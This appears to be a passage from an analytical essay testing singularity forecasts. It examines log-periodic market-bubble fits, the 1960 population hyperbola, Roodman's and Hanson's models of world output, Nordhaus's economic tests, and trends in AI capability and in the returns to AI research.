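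To guard against selective reporting, Sornette's group at ETH Zurich sealed its forecasts in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009). The group published a digital fingerprint of each document so that nobody could alter it unnoticed, and promised to reveal all the forecasts six months later. Two of the first four, for Brazilian shares and gold, came true within the forecast period. A bond index had left its bubble just before the forecast, and cotton was still rising when the period ended.

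In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) gave at least 15 of the 25 dated forecasts in a later round the top mark on a scale they called "somewhat subjective". At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data the group used. A single fall across many markets could account for most of the successes, so they are much weaker evidence than 15 independent successes would be. Sealing forecasts would still be good practice for anyone who predicts a singularity.

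*Log-periodicity* (Grobys, 2025) measured how often the method detects a bubble where there is none. Grobys built 1,000 artificial histories by drawing at random from the monthly returns of the S&P 500 share index from 1871 to 2022. These have the ups and downs of real markets but no pattern leading to a critical time. Grobys fitted the formula to each one and applied the usual check, which is whether the gaps between the data and the curve keep returning to zero. The check is supposed to give a false alarm 1% of the time. It gave one for 84.8% of the monthly series and for 82.8% of a second set based on daily returns.

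A curve with seven adjustable constants can stay close to almost any wandering series, so the gaps between the curve and the data look well behaved whether or not the theory is right. An earlier study reported a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, but it generated its artificial series with a standard volatility model that Grobys considers too simple. If a check gives a positive result for 83% of patternless series, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2 and can raise a prior of 5% to no more than 6%.

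The remedy is to repeat the entire procedure on artificial data and use those results to set the threshold for a positive result. Sornette and Johansen had themselves used shuffled data in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*. Unlike the real Nasdaq index, none of their 10,000 shuffled versions had four or more falls of over 16.5%. This is good evidence that large crashes aren't just due to chance. They acknowledged that such a test can reject chance as an explanation but can't confirm a particular theory.

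A simple power law has fewer constants and should give fewer false alarms, but the rate may still not be low. For a singularity forecast, the analyst would have to generate artificial series of noisy exponential growth and repeat every choice made with the real data, including which quantity to use and when to start the series.

The correction also undermines a forecast of a singularity. *A finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the US equity market* (Grobys, 2023) had fitted the bubble formula to the same monthly S&P 500 data and found a critical time in 2050, with a 95% interval from December 2043 to December 2050, which seemed to support Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052. With the corrected threshold, the evidence for the pattern disappears, because about 60% of the artificial histories passed the check at least as convincingly as the real one. A simpler test in the 2025 paper found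 signs of faster-than-exponential growth in the monthly data, a result that chance would produce about 4% of the time. US share prices may well have accelerated since 1871, but that test gives no date for a singularity.

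## What population and economic data show

The longest test so far of a published singularity date used world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a power-law curve to about two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity in November 2026. That month ended with a little over 8 billion people alive. Economic growth has slowed much less than population growth, so the historical case for a singularity now rests mostly on economic output.

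### The 1960 forecast

In most species, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people might be different, because they communicate and can act together against nature instead of competing with one another. If so, a larger population could grow faster. To check, they gathered 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found the best-fitting curve:

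N = (1.79 × 10¹¹)/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. The exponent, estimated from the data, was almost exactly that of the simplest hyperbola, q = 1. The critical time had a margin of 5.5 years either way, which was too wide to support predicting a specific day. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that 13 November was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

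The table compares the formula's mid-year values with the actual population. The milestones up to 1999 come from Johansen and Sornette, and the 2023 figure comes from Yakovenko.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.06 |

For more than thirty years after the forecast, world population was larger than predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms observes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date.

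The growth rate had fallen below the formula's rate much earlier, during the 1970s. The formula gives 1.7% for 1968 and 2.1% for 1980, but the actual rate peaked at about 2.1% in the late 1960s and had dropped to 1.8% by 1980. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) likewise dates the growing divergence to the late 1970s. Total population stayed ahead of the curve for another two decades only because of the lead it had already built up. The growth rate is therefore useful for testing a growth curve, because it can show a failure long before the total does.

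The formula had clearly failed before 2026. For 2023, it gave almost seven times the actual population. Even with the critical time moved eleven years later, twice the stated margin, and the other constants unchanged, it would have given about 13 billion people for 2023. This failure is evidence against the claim that population would stay on its old curve, but it has no bearing on whether population followed a hyperbola before the 1970s or whether something else is following one now.

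Von Foerster's group could also say that their forecast was conditional. They wrote in their subtitle that population would approach infinity *if* it grew as it had for two millennia, and they urged governments to bring family size down to just above two children. Births per woman did fall by half worldwide, from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, but nothing in their equation could produce such a fall. A conditional forecast like this is hard to fault, but it doesn't help in judging whether the past pattern of growth will continue.

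A single hyperbola now seems to fit less of the past than previously claimed. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, Yakovenko finds that a hyperbola with a critical time of 2030 fits well only from about 1700 to 2000. Up to 1700, population followed a slower curve with a critical time of 3130. The number of people added each year then roughly quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A forecaster who fitted the earlier curve in 1700 would have predicted a critical time 1,100 years later than the one that fits the next three centuries.

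*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* defends the 1960 formula, but only as the best description of the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution. It also reports that later fits gave exponents from 0.7 to 1.

Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The new formula is symmetrical about that year, so population would fall as fast as it rose and return to its 1998 level of 5.8 billion by 2062. This decline comes from the choice of formula, not from a forecast of births and deaths. The slowdown since 2000 is solid evidence against the old hyperbola, but it doesn't support this particular replacement.

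### How firm is 2052?

It is too early to check Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052, give or take ten years, but the estimate is less precise than that range suggests. When they assumed critical times of 2030, 2040 and 2050, the population data gave values for q of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, another case of the trade-off between t_c and q. When they let the critical time vary, a plain power law put it in 2078, with q = 1.9. The best fit moved to 2056 only after they added swings that quicken towards the end, as in their model of market bubbles, and the second-best fit was in 2079.

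The ten-year margin came from repeating the fit on altered versions of the same series, with a few points removed from the start or the end, or one added. Seven of the eight versions gave similar dates. The version that stopped in 1970 gave a clearly different date, outside the quoted range, which is worrying because a forecaster working in 1970 would have had only that version. The margin describes how far the date moves when a few data points change, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

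Their strongest argument was that population, world output and share prices all pointed to about the same critical time. But they tried critical times of 2040, 2050 and 2060 for world output and judged all three satisfactory, so the output data did not determine a date. They also fitted a power law to the logarithm of output but to population itself. A power law in the logarithm describes much faster growth than a power law in output. The two series can still share a critical time, but the agreement is less impressive than if both had followed the same law.

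The share-price fit gave a critical time of 2053 and predicted that the Dow Jones index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. To reach 100,000 by the end of 2026, it would then have had to grow to two and a half times 40,000 in under three years. The early forecast was quite good for one made in 2000, but the predicted acceleration is behind schedule.

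### Roodman's model of world output

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) is the most careful attempt to derive a forecast from economic history. The version posted in May 2026 has the same text as the June 2020 version. Roodman estimated gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, back to 10,000 BCE. The series starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

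In simplified form, the model is

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. The feedback exponent r is 1 + B, so without the shocks any B above zero leads to a singularity, provided that growth is strong enough to outweigh any decay from a negative δ.

Shocks to output have lasting effects because growth depends on output. A plague that reduces output also slows later growth, so it can delay later inventions. Most earlier studies fitted a smooth curve and treated departures from it as separate errors. Roodman instead used mathematics from the pricing of financial options to calculate how a shock at one moment changes the odds of later outcomes.

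Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time output grows about 3.5-fold, and q is about 1.8. In simulations starting from 2019 output, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The fitted model gives a chance of about one in 10⁶⁹ that this explosion never happens, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make it possible but not inevitable.

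Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, shows how much the model's outcomes can vary by chance. In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, one history explodes before 3000 BCE and others still haven't exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date is 1527 CE.

Changing the data has moderate effects on the forecast:

| Data used | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
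| 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with early output revised down | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with early output revised up | 0.62 | 2043 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Same, with the economist Brad De Long's output estimates | 0.52 | 2022 |

Roodman included most of these variants to show that the result is robust, and B does stay within a fairly narrow range. But the median date was 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, which counts against the model. A shift of 16 years over 19 years is much closer to the year-for-year shift expected under exponential growth than to the fixed date expected under hyperbolic growth. The median date in the version based on De Long's figures has already passed.

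The model does worse with other series. It gives a median explosion year of 2175 when fitted to population alone. Its simulations typically explode before 6600 BCE when it is fitted to output per person, because it can't reproduce thousands of years of near-stagnation followed by sudden growth.

### What Roodman makes of an impossible forecast

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He gives three reasons why the equation must fail before then:

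- Real economies invest and invent in separate steps, so growth can't compound continuously.
- People would change how much they consume and invest as growth took off, whereas the model keeps their behaviour fixed.
- Production uses up natural resources, and the energy available on Earth is limited.

Roodman notes that the first of these would still allow output to become stupendously large, and he regards AI as the most plausible cause. The third could instead make output collapse. In a related model, he added a resource that economic activity depletes. Growth accelerated as before, but output crashed when the resource ran out. He concludes that the world economy is less stable in both directions than conventional forecasts assume.

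He presents the model as an outside view. The inside view starts from present trends. Population growth is slowing and poorer countries are catching up with richer ones, so world economic growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less. An observer with that outlook would have failed to predict both the agricultural and the industrial revolutions, which is a good reason to give some weight to the longer record.

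How much weight to give Roodman's model is a matter of judgement. If a forecaster gives it 10% and gives the rest to forecasts with no explosion, the chance of an explosion by 2047 is 5%. If growth since 1990 is four times as probable under those forecasts, the weight falls to 2.7% and the chance to 1.4%. The forecaster shouldn't add this figure to a prior based on the feedback between people and ideas, because the same historical growth is a large part of the evidence for that feedback.

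### Two centuries that don't fit

The model has the most difficulty with the period that has the best data. Roodman tested it by fitting only the data before each date and checking where the next value fell among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, because growth sped up more abruptly in the nineteenth century than the model predicted. If the model were right, the chance of three such results in a row would be one in a thousand for any three given dates, and about 1% somewhere among the 14 dates tested. Since 1990, the results have all been low because growth has been slower than predicted.

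A curve with q = 1.8 and a critical time of 2047 should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year. With the same q, a 2019 growth rate of 3.7% would put the critical time in about 2068, and a rate of 3% would put it in about 2079. The headline date of 2047 therefore depends on an acceleration that had not happened by 2019.

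Growth has accelerated even less in the richest countries. In the US, growth in output per person has been very steady since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year. Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain, because standard models produce it only if some input grows at a constant rate. Population is the obvious candidate for that input, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person stayed about the same.

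This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats constant growth as the default, but it doesn't justify the forecast. Roodman's single equation contains only output, so it can't account for the demographic transition, which broke the link between higher output and more people. If AI restored that link, the old acceleration might resume, perhaps much faster than before. But we can't use a model fitted to past output to predict when AI will be good enough to do that.

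### Garfinkel's objections

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) concluded that we know very little about growth rates before modern times. He examined the sources for premodern growth, including archaeological data that he thought economists had not used before. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The better-grounded archaeological data, if anything, conflicted slightly with hyperbolic growth.

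A one-third change in a single population estimate can create or remove an ancient acceleration in growth. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 300 million in the year 1 and 600 million in 1600, population doubled about every 1,600 years throughout, which is exponential growth. If there were only 200 million in the year 1, the doubling time fell from about 1,800 years between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 to about 1,000 years between then and 1600, so growth accelerated. Researchers who compile these estimates put the uncertainty for the year 1 at plus or minus 75%, so both figures are well within range.

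Roodman checked whether errors in the early figures would matter by raising or lowering all of them together. B hardly changed, as the table of variants shows. But this check doesn't cover an error in a single figure in the middle of the record, and whether the data show growth accelerating between the farming and industrial eras depends on such a figure.

Everyone agrees that growth rates rose enormously in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel's second objection is that a one-off change from one kind of economy to another would explain this rise at least as well as a hyperbolic trend that began with farming. If it was a one-off change, there is no long trend to extrapolate. He adds that the theory linking population and ideas probably overstates innovation's role in premodern growth, and that its predictions depend on how one estimates a key parameter.

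Roodman's main reply was that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim, and Garfinkel accepted this criticism. In much of his critique, Garfinkel tested whether growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds roughly that pattern in De Long's data, and Kremer found it for population. But any B above 0 is enough for accelerating growth and a singularity. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is nine standard errors below 1, so he also rejects the proportional version.

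In the same discussion, Garfinkel reported that when he used population data only up to 1700, the plausible range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, so the data are compatible with plain exponential growth, but they are also compatible with a B close to Roodman's. The small standard error on Roodman's estimate is valid only if one equation governs the entire period, which Garfinkel disputes.

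One commenter on Garfinkel's post made a better defence of continuous acceleration. Discarding the unreliable data removes evidence both for and against the hyperbola. The remaining data mostly cover the period since 1500 and show growth speeding up over several centuries. A model with separate growth eras needs more constants, and the commenter saw no reason to think it more likely before seeing the data. Garfinkel's case also relies partly on historians' accounts of distinct eras, which rest on imperfect evidence too. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, which seems about right. Putting much more than even odds on a long hyperbolic trend would be a mistake.

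### Hanson's growth modes

Even if history consists of distinct eras, growth could accelerate again. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as a few periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. Hanson tried two versions. One adds four exponentials. The other, which he prefers, uses three and lets the change from one to the next be sudden or gradual.

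| Mode | Doubling time, four exponentials | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the first version and 1.7% for the second, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. The exponentials have several more constants, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The comparison is still unfair to the hyperbola in one respect, because Hanson used a smooth curve that has to pass close to every point, whereas under Roodman's version history would stray from its trend for centuries at a time. Nobody has shown that the exponentials would beat that version by a similar margin.

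Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming that its speedup and timing will follow the pattern of earlier ones. Each earlier mode sped up growth by a factor of more than 100, so the next should have a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The last two to end each lasted eight or nine doublings of output. The industrial mode has already exceeded that, so this rule gives start dates that have passed, 1976 and 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson concludes that a new mode could well arrive within a century.

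The doubling time looks more precise than it is, because it comes from three past jumps, one of which is from the growth of animal brains over 550 million years to the growth of the human population. The dates are even less reliable. When Hanson repeated the exercise with data that stopped in 1900, his preferred version estimated the industrial doubling time almost perfectly but put the changeover in 2060 instead of 2020.

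Growth since he wrote has also been slower than that version predicts. With his constants, the old and new modes should have contributed equally in 2020, with the world economy growing by about 5.5% a year and accelerating. The simpler version, with its 15-year doubling time, implies 4.7% growth. Actual growth averaged 3.7% from 2000 to 2019. Slow recent growth therefore counts against both Hanson's model and Roodman's, so it can't be used to choose between them.

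Roodman objects on theoretical grounds that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, means the seeds of every economic revolution already existed two million years ago, each growing at its own fixed rate. Hanson offers a looser reading in which a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. This reading is more believable, but it doesn't explain why such thresholds exist or where the next one is.

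A sequence of growth modes can also end in a singularity. If every mode lasts about nine doublings and the doubling time shrinks more than a hundredfold from each mode to the next, all the future modes together fit into a finite period. Hanson doubts that the sequence could continue that far, because growth would soon reach physical limits.

### Which data could separate them

The accounts differ most in what they imply about the times between revolutions and about the start of the next one.

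| | Roodman's model | Hanson's modes | A one-off industrial transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from early farming to 1500 | Speeds up, with long interruptions | Steady rate | No lasting trend |
| Start of the next acceleration | Gradual, and already due | Sudden | None implied |
| Growth after that | Rises without limit in the equation | Steady at a much faster rate | Not applicable |

Better estimates of ancient population would help most with the first row, especially estimates from regions that had no contact with one another. A steady growth rate in each region between the arrival of farming and 1500 would favour Hanson, and a rising rate in several regions would favour Roodman. Radiocarbon dates, which archaeologists use as a rough guide to population, show isolated bursts of growth. But the number of dated objects also depends on what people made and what survived, so these data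 may not be good enough to decide between the two.

Future growth data would give a clearer answer, though perhaps too late to be useful. If growth is hyperbolic, the world growth rate should climb from 3% to 4%, 6% and 10% over decades. A new growth mode would give almost no warning in ordinary growth figures. In Hanson's illustration, the growth rate barely rises in 2040, then rises by 6% of its previous value in 2041, for example from 4% to 4.24%. Six years later, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

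Hanson suggests looking for a small part of the economy that is already growing at the new mode's eventual rate, since a new mode should exist in that form for some time. The world's stock of AI chips, which tripled in 2025, is an obvious candidate. But he also warns that many small sectors grow much faster than the economy and nearly all slow down as they become large, so fast growth in one sector is weak evidence of a new mode.

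### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for signs of an approaching singularity in economic data. The tests depend on whether information and computing can replace the other things that people use and buy. If they can't, computers get cheaper as they improve, but growth depends on whatever hasn't improved. If substitution is possible, several economic measures should shift before total output explodes.

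| Measure | What should happen as a singularity approaches | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | It keeps rising | Rapidly improving technology does more of the work |
| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100% | Owners of machines receive what workers used to earn |
| Capital compared with output | It rises faster and faster | The economy reinvests its output in more machines |
| Computing's share of all capital | It rises towards 100% | Computing replaces other equipment |
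| Spending on information products | Its share rises even as their prices fall | Consumers choose them over other goods |

Nordhaus (2021) found that most of the tests were negative and concluded that a singularity was not near. The rise in capital's share of income was one of the few signs in its favour.

How quickly capital's share of income should rise depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of capital per worker. If σ is below 1, capital's share falls as machines accumulate, and there is no singularity of this kind.

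Suppose that σ is 1.25 and capital receives 40% of income. If capital per worker grows by 5% a year, capital's share of income takes about 270 years to reach 90%. If AI raises that growth to 50% a year, it takes about 32 years. A slow rise in the share today is therefore compatible with a singularity centuries away or with none. A sudden rise could have other causes, such as weaker competition between firms. The share is most useful alongside productivity, because an AI-driven explosion in growth should raise both.

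Productivity is the hardest test to pass. It requires a sustained rise in growth, but US output per person has grown steadily for two centuries, even as electricity, computers and the internet arrived. The 2.5% annual growth that economists expected by 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would not show such a rise either, because the US economy grew faster than that in the late 1990s before the boom faded.

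Investment has changed more. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips and data centres absorb almost 1% of world output in 2026, which would be roughly 4% of world investment, so computing's share of capital is probably rising. But national accounts count a data centre as output as soon as a company builds it, so an investment boom can raise measured growth before AI has made anyone more productive. To pass the productivity test, growth would have to keep rising after the boom had levelled off.

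## What AI capability and AI research data show

If AI is going to speed up technological change, AI's own progress should speed up well before the world economy does. Test scores can show whether AI systems are improving faster than they used to, and AI companies' internal records can show whether AI is causing the speedup.

The likelihood ratios in this section compare two hypotheses. One is that AI's help with AI research has already made AI capabilities grow hyperbolically. The other is steady exponential growth, in which the growth rate may step up when a new training method arrives but doesn't keep rising as AI improves. A ratio above 1 favours hyperbolic growth, and all the ratios are rough judgements. They would all be closer to 1 if the first hypothesis were that hyperbolic growth starts only after AI takes over research, since that version predicts little about the data so far.

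### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is the widest comparison of growth curves for AI. It uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code

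Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a line with one possible bend, a pair of separate lines, four curves that accelerate smoothly without diverging, and a hyperbola. In the pair, one line fits reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, and the other fits all other models.

Epoch AI scored each curve by fitting it to the early part of the record, measuring its prediction error over the next six months, then adding one more result and repeating the process. It also checked whether removing a little of the data would change which curve scored best.

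Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. On the other three, the pair of lines predicted best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on ECI and the logged time horizon, so this result describes a step from one exponential to a faster one. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact shape.

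The timing suggests that feedback didn't cause the step, and a new way of training models explains it much better. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. As late as March 2026, AI was completing only 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with light supervision, so it can't have been doing much of the research two years earlier.

WeirdML is also weak evidence against a general feedback effect. If AI were speeding up all of AI research, models should improve faster even on tasks that companies hadn't trained them for. WeirdML is closer to such a task than the other three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

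The study is less informative about singularities than its list of curves suggests. Epoch AI fitted a hyperbola of the form a + b/(t₀ − t), where t₀ is the critical time, to the logarithm of the time horizon. If the time horizon itself followed the usual hyperbola, a power-law divergence, its logarithm would rise much more slowly, as −q ln(t₀ − t). For example, as the time left until t₀ falls from four years to two and then to one, a power law with q = 2 multiplies the time horizon by 4 at each step, while Epoch AI's hyperbola with b = 4 multiplies it by 2.7 and then by 7.4. The study therefore tested a far more explosive curve than the usual hyperbola, which might have done as well as the other accelerating curves.

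A hyperbola predicts faster progress and the rival hypothesis predicts a step with a known cause, so the likelihood ratio for this study is about 1.

### The S-curve forecast

The same time horizons can also suggest that progress is about to stall. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. METR had placed the inflection point of its own S-curve far in the future.

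The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison has the same flaw as the 2025 hyperbola for time horizons, because the S-curve minimises errors in the raw values, while METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and describe the S-curve as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

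New data have since ruled it out. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Time horizons were about 100 minutes at that point, in June 2025, so the ceiling would be a little over three hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a time horizon of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, although the lower end of the interval is under two hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks by November 2026.

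Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, which multiplies one S-curve for the underlying AI model by another for its reasoning. The first has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so only data from the past few months can test it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025. Doubling every seven months, as in METR's original trend, would have raised that to about 9.5 hours a year later, and the flattening curve should be lower still. The actual figure is 27 hours, nearly three times as high. The tasks have changed, but these results don't look like a plateau.

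The theory behind the model holds up better than its dates. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points looks exponential for a long time. Each technology that hasn't yet levelled off adds the same amount to the growth rate, so the rate falls by that amount whenever one levels off. Exponential growth can therefore last only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. The model can't predict when breakthroughs will stop, so if growth continues, an advocate could say that another breakthrough has postponed the plateau.

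The S-curve forecast of a plateau in 2025 or 2026 failed. But the hyperbolic and exponential hypotheses both predicted continued growth, so the likelihood ratio between them is again about 1.

### Step or divergence

METR's estimates of how quickly time horizons double depend on the starting date and the tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer.

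| Data used | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling times are shorter for later starting dates, as they would be if growth were hyperbolic. A one-time increase in the growth rate would produce the same pattern, because a later starting date leaves out more of the slow period.

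Changing the tasks had an effect almost as large as some of the claimed accelerations. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the trend even though the models were the same. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

Doubling times for separate periods are more useful. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls linearly and reaches zero at the critical time, whatever the value of q. If it kept falling by 50 days a year, as it did from 2024 to 2025, it would reach about 65 days by November 2026 and zero in early 2028.

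Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is shorter than Greenblatt's figure for 2025 but much longer than the hyperbola predicts. It equals tenfold growth per year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, posted early in 2026, estimated the same pace for horizons since 2024, up from about threefold a year before that. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Growth seems not to have slowed or sped up since the post appeared, which fits a step to a faster exponential.

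The evidence against a hyperbola is fairly weak, because the gap between 65 and 110 days isn't much larger than the 34 days by which METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell when it changed its tasks. A likelihood ratio of 0.7 seems fair.

Short bursts of progress are even less informative. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of two months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That range is consistent with anything from no progress to a doubling every three weeks.

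Because of the jump, Ajeya Cotra of METR revised a forecast that was only a month old. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes the original forecast, which extended the exponential trend with a small allowance for faster growth. The forecast's median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The later figure of 27 hours is close to that median. The match is less impressive because the tasks changed, but an exponential with a modest adjustment has predicted 2026 quite well.

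Combined revenue can appear to be heading for a singularity when companies are growing exponentially at different rates. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The rate rose because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, made up an increasing share of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold. A hyperbola fitted to the combined growth rates becomes infinite in 2028, but the combined rate would stop rising at tenfold unless something else changed. Since two exponentials explain the figures completely, the figures are about equally likely with or without a singularity, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.

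### How researchers estimate the returns to AI research

Capability curves say little about feedback, because better training methods and more chips can also bend them upwards. A more direct approach is to measure how much progress AI companies get from extra research. The earlier equation for the efficiency of AI software, A, can be written as a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δL^λ/A^β

As before, λ reflects how much extra research effort, L, helps, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If efficiency has been growing at a constant rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must have grown equally fast. That means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

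λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency)/(growth rate of effort)

Researchers can measure efficiency by comparing how much computing power successive models need to reach the same test score. They usually measure effort by the number of researchers or the amount a company spends on them. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. Because this ratio is above 1, growth would accelerate if AI did all the research.

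| Estimate | λ/β |
|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, central estimates for three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| *Rebooting the singularity*, corrected 90% interval | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Chan and colleagues, central values of λ and β | 1.4 |
| Computer chips from 1971 to 2014, from Bloom's figures | about 5 |

The AI estimates are all centred above 1, but they aren't independent and cover only a few years. Constant growth is also a strong assumption. When growth speeds up or slows down, researchers have to estimate λ and β separately, which takes more data than is yet available for AI.

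The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a less favourable conclusion, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They concluded from a model of the feedback loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Like Thorstad's similar argument, this lowers r but does not show that λ/β is below 1.

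These estimates of r matter most for a future in which AI does the research. If r really is about 1.4, hyperbolic growth is likely after full automation. But if poor measurement of research effort is about as likely to produce estimates above 1 as a true r above 1 is, the estimates should hardly change anyone's view. The dispute over computing power is largely about whether researchers measured effort badly.

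### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

AI research requires people to design experiments and chips to run them, and companies have increased both. OpenAI's total computing capacity, for instance, has grown about fourfold a year. A study that counts only researchers will credit them with progress that extra experiments made possible.

Suppose again that efficiency triples and the research staff doubles every year, and suppose also that computing power for experiments quadruples. If AI then replaces the staff while the number of chips stays fixed, growth accelerates only if the ratio in the last column of the table is above 1.

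| What drives research | Growth in effort per year | Estimated λ/β | Ratio after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour alone | 2-fold | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Labour and computing power equally | 2.8-fold | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Computing power alone | 4-fold | 0.8 | 0 |

In the middle row, computing power lowers the ratio in two ways. Counting it as an input reduces the estimated returns, and after automation, AI can multiply only half of the inputs.

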